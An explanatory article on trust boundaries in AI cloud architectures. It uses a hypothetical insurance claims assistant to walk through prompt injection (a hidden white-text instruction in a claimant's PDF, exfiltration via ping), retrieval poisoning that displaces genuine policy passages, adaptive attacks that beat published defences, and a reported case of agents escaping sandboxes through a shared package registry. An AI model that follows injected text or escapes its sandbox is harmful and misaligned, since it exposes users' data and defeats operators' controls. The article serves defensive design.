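# Trust boundaries in AI cloud architectures: how prompt injection, hallucination and tool misuse cross security domains

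## The parts of an AI cloud system and the boundaries between them

An AI assistant in the cloud is a set of separate programs that pass text to one another. A language model produces the answers. Other programs verify the user's identity, find documents, call outside services, run code and keep records. These programs may belong to several companies. A trust boundary is a point where data, instructions or authority pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Security engineers use these boundaries to decide where a system needs checks. The boundaries are harder to draw for an AI assistant than for ordinary software, because the language model reads text from untrusted sources and then produces the requests that the other parts carry out.

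### Five terms from computer security

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples of trust boundaries, including those between the public internet and a private network, between two processes on one machine, and between virtual machines. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication (proof of who is calling) and authorisation (a check of what the caller may do), and the receiving side may have to validate the data or block it. An online shop has a trust boundary between the customer's browser and the shop's server. Because the customer controls the browser, the server looks up the price itself and ignores any price sent with the order.

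The phrase "trust boundary" is about two decades old. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* finds it in the 2003 edition of the handbook *Writing Secure Code* but not in the 2002 edition. The post also discusses the narrower term "security boundary", which at Microsoft has come to mean a trust boundary that the company has long defended robustly. A trust boundary on a diagram therefore marks where a check belongs, whether or not anyone has built one.

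A security domain is a set of parts under one owner and one set of access rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the term similarly in its glossary, requiring a security policy and a single administering authority. A login that opens an employer's mail, calendar and payroll works inside one domain. The employee's bank is another domain, even when both sites are open in the same browser.

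The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system's security rules to hold. "Trusted" means only that everything else depends on these parts. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware and firmware as well as software. On a laptop, a fault in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can expose every user's files, whereas a fault in a photo editor may spoil some photographs.

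*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also uses the kernel as its example. It places a reference monitor inside the trusted computing base to check every requested action against a policy before the action happens. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel opens it only if the user has permission to read it. The control standard in CSF Tools' *AC-25* requires that nobody can tamper with the reference monitor, that every request goes through it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

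A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority. Norm Hardy describes the original case in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

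The compiler's code was correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which applied to which file. A list of forbidden names would have needed a new entry for every new sensitive file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give the compiler.

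### One request through the claims assistant

In a hypothetical example, insurers A and B rent an AI claims assistant from the same software company, the operator. The operator rents storage, servers and GPUs (the processors that run large models) from a cloud provider. A and B are tenants, customers who share the same cloud system. The assistant reads documents that claimants upload, and it can query claim records, fetch web pages, run code and send email.

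An adjuster at insurer A opens a claim for a burst pipe. The adjuster asks the assistant to compare the plumber's estimate with the policy and to write to the claimant about anything missing. The request goes first to the API gateway, the server that receives requests from outside the system. The gateway verifies the adjuster's login token, identifies the adjuster as belonging to tenant A and passes the request to the orchestrating program.

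*MemLineage* (2026) describes the orchestrating program as a host process that drives the model in a loop and, between turns, calls tools and consults memory. It also holds keys on behalf of the user and others. The program assembles the context window, which combines instructions, documents and tool results into the single sequence of text that the model reads before it answers.

The documents come from two stores. Object storage keeps the uploaded files, including the plumber's estimate. A vector database keeps passages from those files and from the policies, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes the usual retrieval sequence. A retriever converts the question into an embedding and searches for the passages with the closest embeddings. The system then appends their text to the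 context.

The context window then goes to a model server, where the model runs on a GPU that also serves insurer B. The model returns text, in this case a structured request to look up the claimant's policy. The request reaches the claims database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data sources. The official MCP documentation divides the work among a host (here the orchestrating program), clients inside the host, and servers, which are programs that offer tools or data. Each client communicates with exactly one server. The full conversation stays with the host, which is responsible for enforcing the boundaries between servers.

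The system adds the policy record to the context window and runs the model again. The model writes a short program to add up the items in the estimate, which runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment separate from the host machine. In another round, the model calls the email tool. In Dehghantanha's pipeline, the loop continues until the task is done, the budget runs out or the model refuses. The reply returns to the adjuster through the gateway, and each part that handled the request writes an entry to the logs.

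| Part | Who runs it | Whose data it holds | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | The adjuster | Insurer A's | The adjuster's |
| API gateway | The operator | Login tokens and requests from both insurers | The operator's, to admit or refuse |
| Orchestrating program | The operator | The request and all the text in its context window | The adjuster's, plus the operator's keys to stores and tools |
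| Object storage and vector database | The cloud provider; the operator sets the access rules | Files from A, B and their claimants | The operator's service account |
| Model server | The operator, on the cloud provider's GPUs | Context windows from A and B while requests run | None over tools or records: it returns text |
| MCP servers | The operator, or an outside supplier of a tool | Claim records, web pages, outgoing email | A service credential that covers both insurers |
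| Code sandbox | The operator, on the cloud provider's machine | A copy of the estimate | The files and network routes that the operator opens to it |
| Log store | The operator | Extracts from everything above | Write access for every part, read access for the operator's staff |

The adjuster's own authority reaches only as far as the orchestrating program. Beyond it, the parts act on credentials that the operator issued, and these do not show whether a query to the claims database was made for an adjuster at A or at B. Hardy's compiler was in the same position. The "who runs it" column also depends on what the operator rents. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI divides duties differently depending on whether the customer buys a finished application, a platform or bare infrastructure. If the operator called a hosted model instead of running one, the provider would run the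 model server.

### Eight boundaries

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, treats a boundary as the place where a class of untrusted data meets a class of privileged operation, and attaches one yes-or-no question to each. The claims assistant has eight boundaries of this sort:

- User to gateway: does this login belong to someone who may open this claim?
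- Outside content to context window: may this text influence what the assistant does next?
- Store to retrieval: does this passage belong to the tenant who is asking?
- Model server to GPU host: does one tenant's work stay out of reach of the other's on the same hardware?
- Model to tool: did someone with the right to do so ask for this call, with these arguments?
- Tool to internal network: may a request from this tool go to this address?
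- Sandbox to host: does this code stay within the files, memory and network routes that the operator gave it?
- Every part to the logs: may everyone who reads the logs see what this entry contains?

Other papers divide such systems differently. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) identifies five boundaries, and *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts seven. The *Isolation* survey argues that boundaries make agents safer when the system's structure enforces them, and that instructions in a prompt are a poor substitute. In the claims assistant, for example, a database account that cannot read B's rows enforces the boundary, whereas a prompt that forbids showing B's claims to A's staff only instructs the model to respect it.

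A single document can cross several of these boundaries. The plumber's estimate enters through an upload, is stored, passes through retrieval into the context window and may influence the arguments of a tool call. The database check at the end of that path receives a well-formed query with no information about what led to it.

### Fixed programs and choices at run time

Insurer A's older web form shows how ordinary boundaries hold. The claim-number field accepts only digits. Code written by one programmer and reviewed by another puts those digits into one slot of one parameterised database query. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the database engine can never interpret input to such a query as an instruction. Before release, a reviewer can list every boundary the form will cross.

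Nobody can write that list for the assistant. Its input is ordinary language, which can contain almost anything, and its next step depends on what the model produces after reading that input. Chen and colleagues trace a request much like the adjuster's and find that developers can only partly fix the control flow, the order in which a program takes its steps, before run time. The burst-pipe request might lead to one database query or to a dozen calls, including a fetch of a web page that the estimate mentions. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists as a risk that agents can call new tools at run time without anyone directing them to.

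The same uncertainty affects permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts an agent with an Android app, which performs a fixed set of tasks. The app's developer selects its permissions from a list, and the user sees them at installation. An agent receives its task in natural language, and the task can change as the work proceeds, so the right permissions change with it. Only some of the adjuster's requests need email, but an operator who cannot predict which ones will be tempted to leave email switched on for all of them.

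Even a well-chosen rule may be written at the wrong level. The people who write rules think in terms of claims and claimants, while the operating system handles files and network packets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap. In its example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but ran ping, a command that tests whether another machine responds, without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out through the address lookup that ping performs. The paper attributes this to excess privilege, because the agent did not need access to every command at every moment with unrestricted arguments.

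Tool calls can still be checked because the tools are ordinary programs with typed inputs. A reference monitor in front of the email tool could block any message whose recipient is not the claimant on file, regardless of what led the model to call the tool. The same paper concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people wanted, and it treats this as an open research problem. The recipient rule takes one line of code, but a rule against telling the claimant more than necessary is much harder to state because someone has to define "necessary" for each claim.

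### Attackers, errors and permissions

Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of adversary, and the claims assistant could face all of them. An outsider might send it requests directly. A claimant or a plumber controls documents that it will read, and the plumber doesn't need an account to do so. A supplier might ship a tampered tool, an employee of the operator can access prompts and secrets, and someone might take over an outside service the assistant relies on, such as the email provider.

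Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the assistant, and indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Poisoning is planting content in training data, a document store, a memory or a tool description so that it affects the model later. A hidden line in a claim is injection when the assistant reads the claim, and it is also poisoning if it is stored in a vector database and can be retrieved later for another adjuster's question.

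Hallucination is model output that states something false or names something that does not exist, such as a package, address or result, and it can happen without an attacker. Tool misuse is a tool call that the system's permissions allow but that the user or owner did not authorise. Chen and colleagues class it as a confused-deputy failure. Escape happens when code in a sandbox gains access to the host machine, the network or another sandbox beyond what the operator granted.

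The same damage can have different causes. Suppose the assistant emails a claimant's medical report to a stranger. An attacker may have planted the instruction in an uploaded document, or the model may have made up a plausible address for the claimant's clinic. Either way, the report went out only because the email tool had overly broad permission to send to any recipient. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the system should block a prohibited action regardless of its cause. Two years earlier, nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, had advised designers to deny a model any asset that they would not give an attacker, although Dehghantanha counts the model's weights among the trusted parts. Narrow permissions do not, however, prevent the assistant from sending the right claimant a letter with a wrong figure in it.

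Agents can also escape their sandboxes without direction from an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one such case, which occurred during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package registry, a service that supplies software libraries, to communicate with one another and get around network restrictions. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The sandboxes restricted direct connections to the internet, but the registry could make outbound requests for the agents, and its writable storage connected runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

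## Prompt injection: how outside text reaches the model as instructions

The orchestrating program rebuilds the context window each time the claims assistant runs its model. For the burst-pipe claim, it starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which describe the job and tell the model to keep insurer A's records separate from insurer B's. It then adds the adjuster's message, the passages the retriever found in the policy and the plumber's estimate, and the result of each tool call as the work proceeds. By the time the model drafts a letter to the claimant, the context window contains text from the operator, the adjuster, the insurer and a plumber none of them has met.

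The program separates these pieces with role markers, reserved codes at the start of each system instruction, user message or tool result. A tokeniser then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and the markers themselves, and replaces each one with a number. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model uses that single row of numbers to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds it to the row and repeats the process.

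Role markers have an effect only because of training. Developers train the model on many conversations that use the same markers, and they reward answers that obey the system prompt and treat tool results as material to work on. The model develops a strong tendency to behave that way, but nothing in its architecture stops a sentence in a tool result from affecting the next tool call. The operator would not want a complete barrier, because the assistant has to use the figures in the estimate. The operator can strip the reserved codes from uploaded files so that nobody can forge one exactly, but it is much harder to strip every sentence that resembles an operator's instruction.

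### How databases and processors keep data apart from commands

Databases once had a similar weakness. A careless version of insurer A's web form would paste the claim number directly into the text of a database command. Anyone who typed a fragment of command language into the field could change what the command did. A prepared statement, the standard way to run the parameterised query described earlier, sends the command first, with a gap for the claim number. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the value, so it treats the value only as data.

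Processors got a comparable fix for injected machine code. An attacker who overruns an input field may be able to write such code into a program's memory and make the processor run it. Operating systems therefore mark each page of memory as writable or executable and avoid pages that are both, and the processor checks the mark whenever it fetches an instruction. David C's own hardware example is the Memory Tagging Extension in ARM processors, which also labels memory and enforces the labels.

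These protections hold whatever the attacker writes, because the component that enforces them doesn't need to interpret the text. In the claims assistant, however, the language model has to distinguish instructions from data, and it does so by interpreting the attacker's text.

### A claimant's PDF

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions from the system or the developer. For example, an adjuster at A might type a request for B's claims that is worded to look like a notice from the operator. The gateway has already identified the adjuster, who could lose their job for trying this.

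Indirect injection is harder to trace. Suppose the claimant uploads the plumber's estimate as a PDF and adds a paragraph, in white type on a white page, containing an instruction to attach another claimant's file to the letter. The adjuster sees only a list of parts and labour. The program that extracts text for the assistant ignores colour, so the hidden paragraph enters the context window along with the prices. If the model follows the instruction, the claims database receives an authenticated query, the email tool receives a well-formed message, and the logs attribute both to the adjuster's session. The claimant was allowed to upload a document but not to direct the assistant. The boundary between outside content and the context window failed, although an attachment rule at the email tool could still have contained the damage.

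This is the confused deputy again, without Hardy's remedy. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", because no equivalent repair exists inside it.

Indirect injection also lets an attacker reach many agents with one message. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes that compromises every agent that summarises it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user, as the claims assistant can.

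### Training, delimiters and classifiers

Developers have tried to teach models to treat text differently depending on its source, because the architecture does not do this itself. Training on an instruction hierarchy gives each source a rank, usually with the system prompt at the top, the user below it, and documents and tool results at the bottom. The developer collects conversations in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked text.

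This is difficult because ordinary documents are full of legitimate instructions. Insurer A's policy might require two photographs for any claim above a certain sum, and the adjuster would expect the assistant to ask for them. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be useless for claims work. The model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write an instruction that seems to belong.

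Delimiters cost less because they need no new training. The application puts special marks around some of the text and tells the model how to treat the text inside, as in Spotlighting. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads the request last.

An injection classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks a document before it reaches the main model, or checks the main model's output afterwards. The operator can add one without changing the main model. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. A trained classifier catches some reworded attacks, but attackers can search for text that it fails to flag. A false alarm may also cause the assistant to refuse an honest claimant's estimate.

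### Attackers who adapt

Most of these defences looked excellent when their inventors tested them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests were too easy, because researchers had mostly replayed fixed lists of old attacks or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences and tailored its attacks to each one. Some of the 12 address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get prohibited content out of the model, and the others address prompt injection.

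Each automated attack ran in a loop in which a program proposed candidate texts, scored the defended system's responses and used the more promising candidates to write the next batch. One version used a language model to rewrite the candidates, another trained the attacking model through reinforcement learning, and a third used gradients, which require access to the target's internal calculations. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

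| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Marks text, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep to the prompt and ignore commands in the data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers that flag suspect text | Above 90% for each |
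| PIGuard | Classifier of the same general type | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these results, because they evaluated each defence with the test from its original paper, and those tests differ.

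The successful texts show what the defences missed. Against StruQ, the attack program usually placed an imitation system prompt in the data. Training had made the model tend to follow such text, and this tendency did not depend reliably on where the text appeared. Against Prompt Sandwiching, one successful text presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this, since the model still treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Other texts resembled office procedures, and the classifiers could not have flagged them without also flagging many legitimate messages.

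These attackers had unlimited computing time, and in the classifier tests their program received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A claimant attacking with a PDF gets no score and may wait days for a letter. That difference offers little reassurance, because the contest participants also had limited feedback and still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a subset of scenarios where the two methods could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for classifiers, which are easy to install and stop careless attacks.

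### Results from 2026

Nasr and colleagues drew on image recognition, where training models on a fixed set of attacks had repeatedly failed. Generating new attacks against the model during training did help. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. The training and the tests both used GPT-Red's approach, so these figures may overstate the model's resistance.

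Another OpenAI test is closer to what an agent might encounter by accident. An agent with a browsing task had access to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to bring out bad behaviour. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

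When a model is trained to resist prompt injection, the variety of the training attacks seems to matter more than their number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. They ran two attack tools against the same small model; PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three kinds of attack that were not in their training data. The most effective of these succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks that simple attacks could already break, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it partly to the tools'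 tendency to reword a trick that works. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Attackers allowed about 250 rewrites each still broke up to 10% of the same 40 tasks.

Much of the outside evidence on commercial models comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government institutes for AI security, reported on a large Gray Swan contest on indirect injection. For Astra's system card, Gray Swan took 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests and estimated that an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. People wrote those attacks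 against earlier systems, so the test does not show how often they would succeed if they had time to develop attacks against Astra itself.

Anthropic's figures have fallen as well, though they vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat also reported that an adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, and that safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. An operator who wants to know how the claims assistant would fare therefore needs to test it with uploads, email and a claims database rather than rely on the bare model's score in a coding exercise.

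Injection test results also depend on which safeguards were active. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark, but its injection tests measured the product as users get it, in which a classifier can block a request and have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. A company that accesses the model through a route without the classifier cannot assume the same result.

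### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. At the 0.21% failure rate that OpenAI measured for indirect injection, the attacker would have a 19% chance after 100 attempts and an 88% chance after 1,000.

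Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for a model from late 2025 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% after a hundred, which is far too high. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6 in the graphical setting. Its success rate was 17.8% after one attempt, which would rise to 79% after eight if the attempts were independent, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200.

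One reason is that an average hides differences between scenarios. A model with a 1% failure rate might fail 1% of the time in every scenario, or it might fail every time in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest. In the second case, a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen scenario are no more likely to produce at least one success than a single attempt. Actual models lie somewhere between these extremes. Similarly, if a model has learned to resist a trick, trying fifty rewordings of it adds little to the attacker's chance of success.

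But if an attacker learns from each failure, the probability of success rises with each attempt, and the formula gives too low an answer when applied to the first attempt's rate. That is how defences with a measured attack success rate of 1% or 2% ended up above 95% in the experiments of Nasr and colleagues.

Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker sends one text to many people. The thousand agents in Anthropic's email example may all run the same model, so the attack will tend to work on most of them or on very few. Defenders can also interrupt a series of attempts. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack and recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal the early tries. In the claims assistant, each attempt leaves a document attached to a named person's claim.

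### Whether anyone can fix it

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one prepared statements gave databases. Every proposed defence tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Developers can make attacks rarer and less harmful, but some risk will remain, and a system that cannot tolerate it may be a bad use for a language model. David C also worries about the history of databases, where injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because websites had spread before their builders adopted the fix. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

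Anthropic's reply is that attack success rates are now low enough to make a practical difference. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and The Decoder, citing the model's system card, reports that attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, their success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and found this more exciting than its other scores. This argument has some merit, since insurers rely on spam filters and fraud checks even though both sometimes fail. An attack that fails 98 times in 100 will also deter many people who would have tried one that usually worked.

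A low success rate means less when the attacker chooses the conditions. The 129 scenarios are unlikely to be a fair sample of everything attackers might do, and even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for human approval. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful injection. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a custom attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. The attack led the agent through steps that each looked reasonable until it ran the attacker's code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. In such a case, an instruction hierarchy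 has no instruction to demote, and a classifier has little to flag. Exploit writers had responded to non-executable memory in much the same way, by chaining together pieces of code that the program already contained.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, supports the same conclusion. It tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims that its attacks succeed more often against the leading models than those in other benchmarks, and that some succeeded against a version of Gemini 4. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting high success rates, just as model developers have an interest in reporting low ones.

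The falling rates justify using the assistant for work in which a successful injection would do little harm, such as a summary that the adjuster checks against the estimate. They are weak grounds for letting a model that reads strangers' documents open every claim at two insurers. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, the assistant could still do almost everything in the burst-pipe request. The claimant is already allowed to see the policy and receive letters about the claim, so the assistant could compare the documents and write to the claimant. It would lose access to everyone else's files, which the adjuster had not asked it to open.

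## Object storage, vector databases and agent memory

An operator can lower a model's privileges while it reads a stranger's text only if the system has recorded whose text it is. The system has that record when the claimant uploads the plumber's estimate, because the upload link belongs to a single claim. Other programs then copy the estimate, split it and convert it into numbers before it reaches the context window, and any of these steps can lose the record of who wrote the text and who may read it.

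### From upload to context window

The operator can issue a signed link, valid for a few minutes, that lets the claimant write one file to one address in object storage but not read anything. Object storage may also hold the model's own files, some of which can run code when a server loads them.

An ingestion program reads the estimate, extracts its text and splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. It sends each passage to an embedding model, then writes the resulting embedding, the passage and labels to the vector database. The labels might identify the insurer, the claim and the original file. The database adds the embedding to an index, often a graph that links each embedding to its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the closest passages, which is much faster than comparing the question with every passage.

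The adjuster's question goes through the same embedding model, and the index returns the k closest passages (the top k). Many systems fetch extra candidates and pass them to a reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together and scores the pair more precisely. Only the highest-scoring passages then reach the context window.

| Step | Who should be able to write | Who should be able to read |
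|---|---|---|
| Object storage | The claimant, one new file at a time; A's staff | A's staff on the claim; the ingestion program |
| Splitting and embedding | The ingestion program | The ingestion program and the embedding model's supplier |
| Index | The ingestion program | The retriever, within the asking insurer's data |
| Query | The adjuster, through the orchestrating program | The retriever and the embedding model's supplier |
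| Top k and reranking | The retriever and the reranker | The orchestrating program |
| Context window | The orchestrating program | The model |

The claimant has no permission to write to the vector database, but the ingestion program copies the claimant's words into it under the operator's authority.

### How a planted passage displaces a genuine one

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding d, it is:

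cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, and each length is the square root of the sum of the embedding's squared numbers. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

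Suppose an adjuster at A asks how long a house may stand empty before the policy stops covering burst pipes, and k is 5. Five genuine passages score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66. A claimant has uploaded a document with a passage that gives the limit as 90 days, and this passage scores 0.83.

| Rank | Before the upload | After the upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.83 (planted) |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
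| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The genuine passage with a score of 0.66 drops to sixth place, so it never enters the model's context window. If that passage contained the policy's real limit of 30 days, nothing in the window contradicts the claimant. The search has worked correctly, since cosine similarity reflects only what a passage is about, not who wrote it or whether it is true.

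Poisoning works only if the retriever returns the planted passage and the passage then changes the model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) Each planted text met the first condition with a copy of the expected question, which brought the text close to that question, and the second with a short paragraph, written by a language model, that stated the false answer as fact. The attacker needed no access to the retriever, the answering model or the other documents.

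With five such texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, a system running Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer 97% of the time. Texts that met only one condition almost always failed. The retriever nearly always returned bare copies of the question, but these produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to steer the model never appeared in the search results, and the system gave the false answer 2% of the time.

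That test favored the attacker because the system retrieved five passages and the five planted texts took about 96% of those places, so the model received almost no genuine evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the results, and it introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that uses a single planted text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and found that they were significantly less successful on expanded versions of the standard datasets.

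### Poisoning tests from 2026

Splitting documents into passages and reranking them both weaken the older attacks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survived in its best passage after splitting. At the smallest passage size, the median for PoisonedRAG documents was 32%. When they wrote documents in which each passage made sense on its own, the median rose to 81%. An attacker can also keep the text short enough to fit into one passage. Zou and colleagues had asked for paragraphs of about 30 words.

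Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker that they had trained only on ordinary documents. They also appended the question to every candidate before reranking, so that planted texts gained no advantage by copying it. PoisonedRAG's success rate against a small Llama model fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and one version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. Yang and colleagues then wrote planted texts in the direct, factual style that rerankers score highly, and altered about 1% of the characters to raise the score. This attack succeeded 72.2% of the time with five planted documents and 58.6% with one.

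Two specialised defences helped less than the reranker had. TrustRAG reduced the new attack's success rate to 48.0% and RobustRAG reduced it to 69.2%. The average answer time rose from about 2 seconds to 10 with TrustRAG and 15 with RobustRAG. An adjuster might tolerate the delay, but even with TrustRAG would still get the false answer about half the time.

Attack success also depends heavily on the answering model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against each of five models, and 7 succeeded against GPT-5.3 and 14 against Llama 4. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested single-document attacks on eight models and found that the most effective attack varied by model. Operators therefore can't assume that test results will hold after a model upgrade.

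Hybrid search, which combines embeddings with word matching, had mixed results against planted documents. In *Semantic Chameleon*, one attack needed its planted documents to appear together in the search results. They did so in 38% of pure embedding searches and in none of the hybrid ones. But in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), planted documents that repeated the user's question pushed genuine evidence out of hybrid results as well. Copying the question helps a document rank higher in both word matching and embedding search.

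Published evaluations report excellent results for filters that look for planted text, but Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, attribute much of that success to the test material. Of the 21 evaluations they reviewed, at least 8 used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, and 5 others used texts whose length or repetition gave them away. When they deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own texts, the retriever still returned 93% of them, and the share that one filter, RAGuard, missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the filter as its designers would deploy it. For insurer A, a false alarm could remove a genuine exclusion from the evidence, the same harm that the planted passage caused.

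A more dependable measure for A is to keep policies in a collection that excludes claimants' uploads, and to answer questions about cover only from that collection. The search then could not retrieve the claimant's 90-day passage for those answers, even if the passage would have scored well. The estimate can still contain false prices, which no search setting will reveal.

### Keeping the two insurers apart

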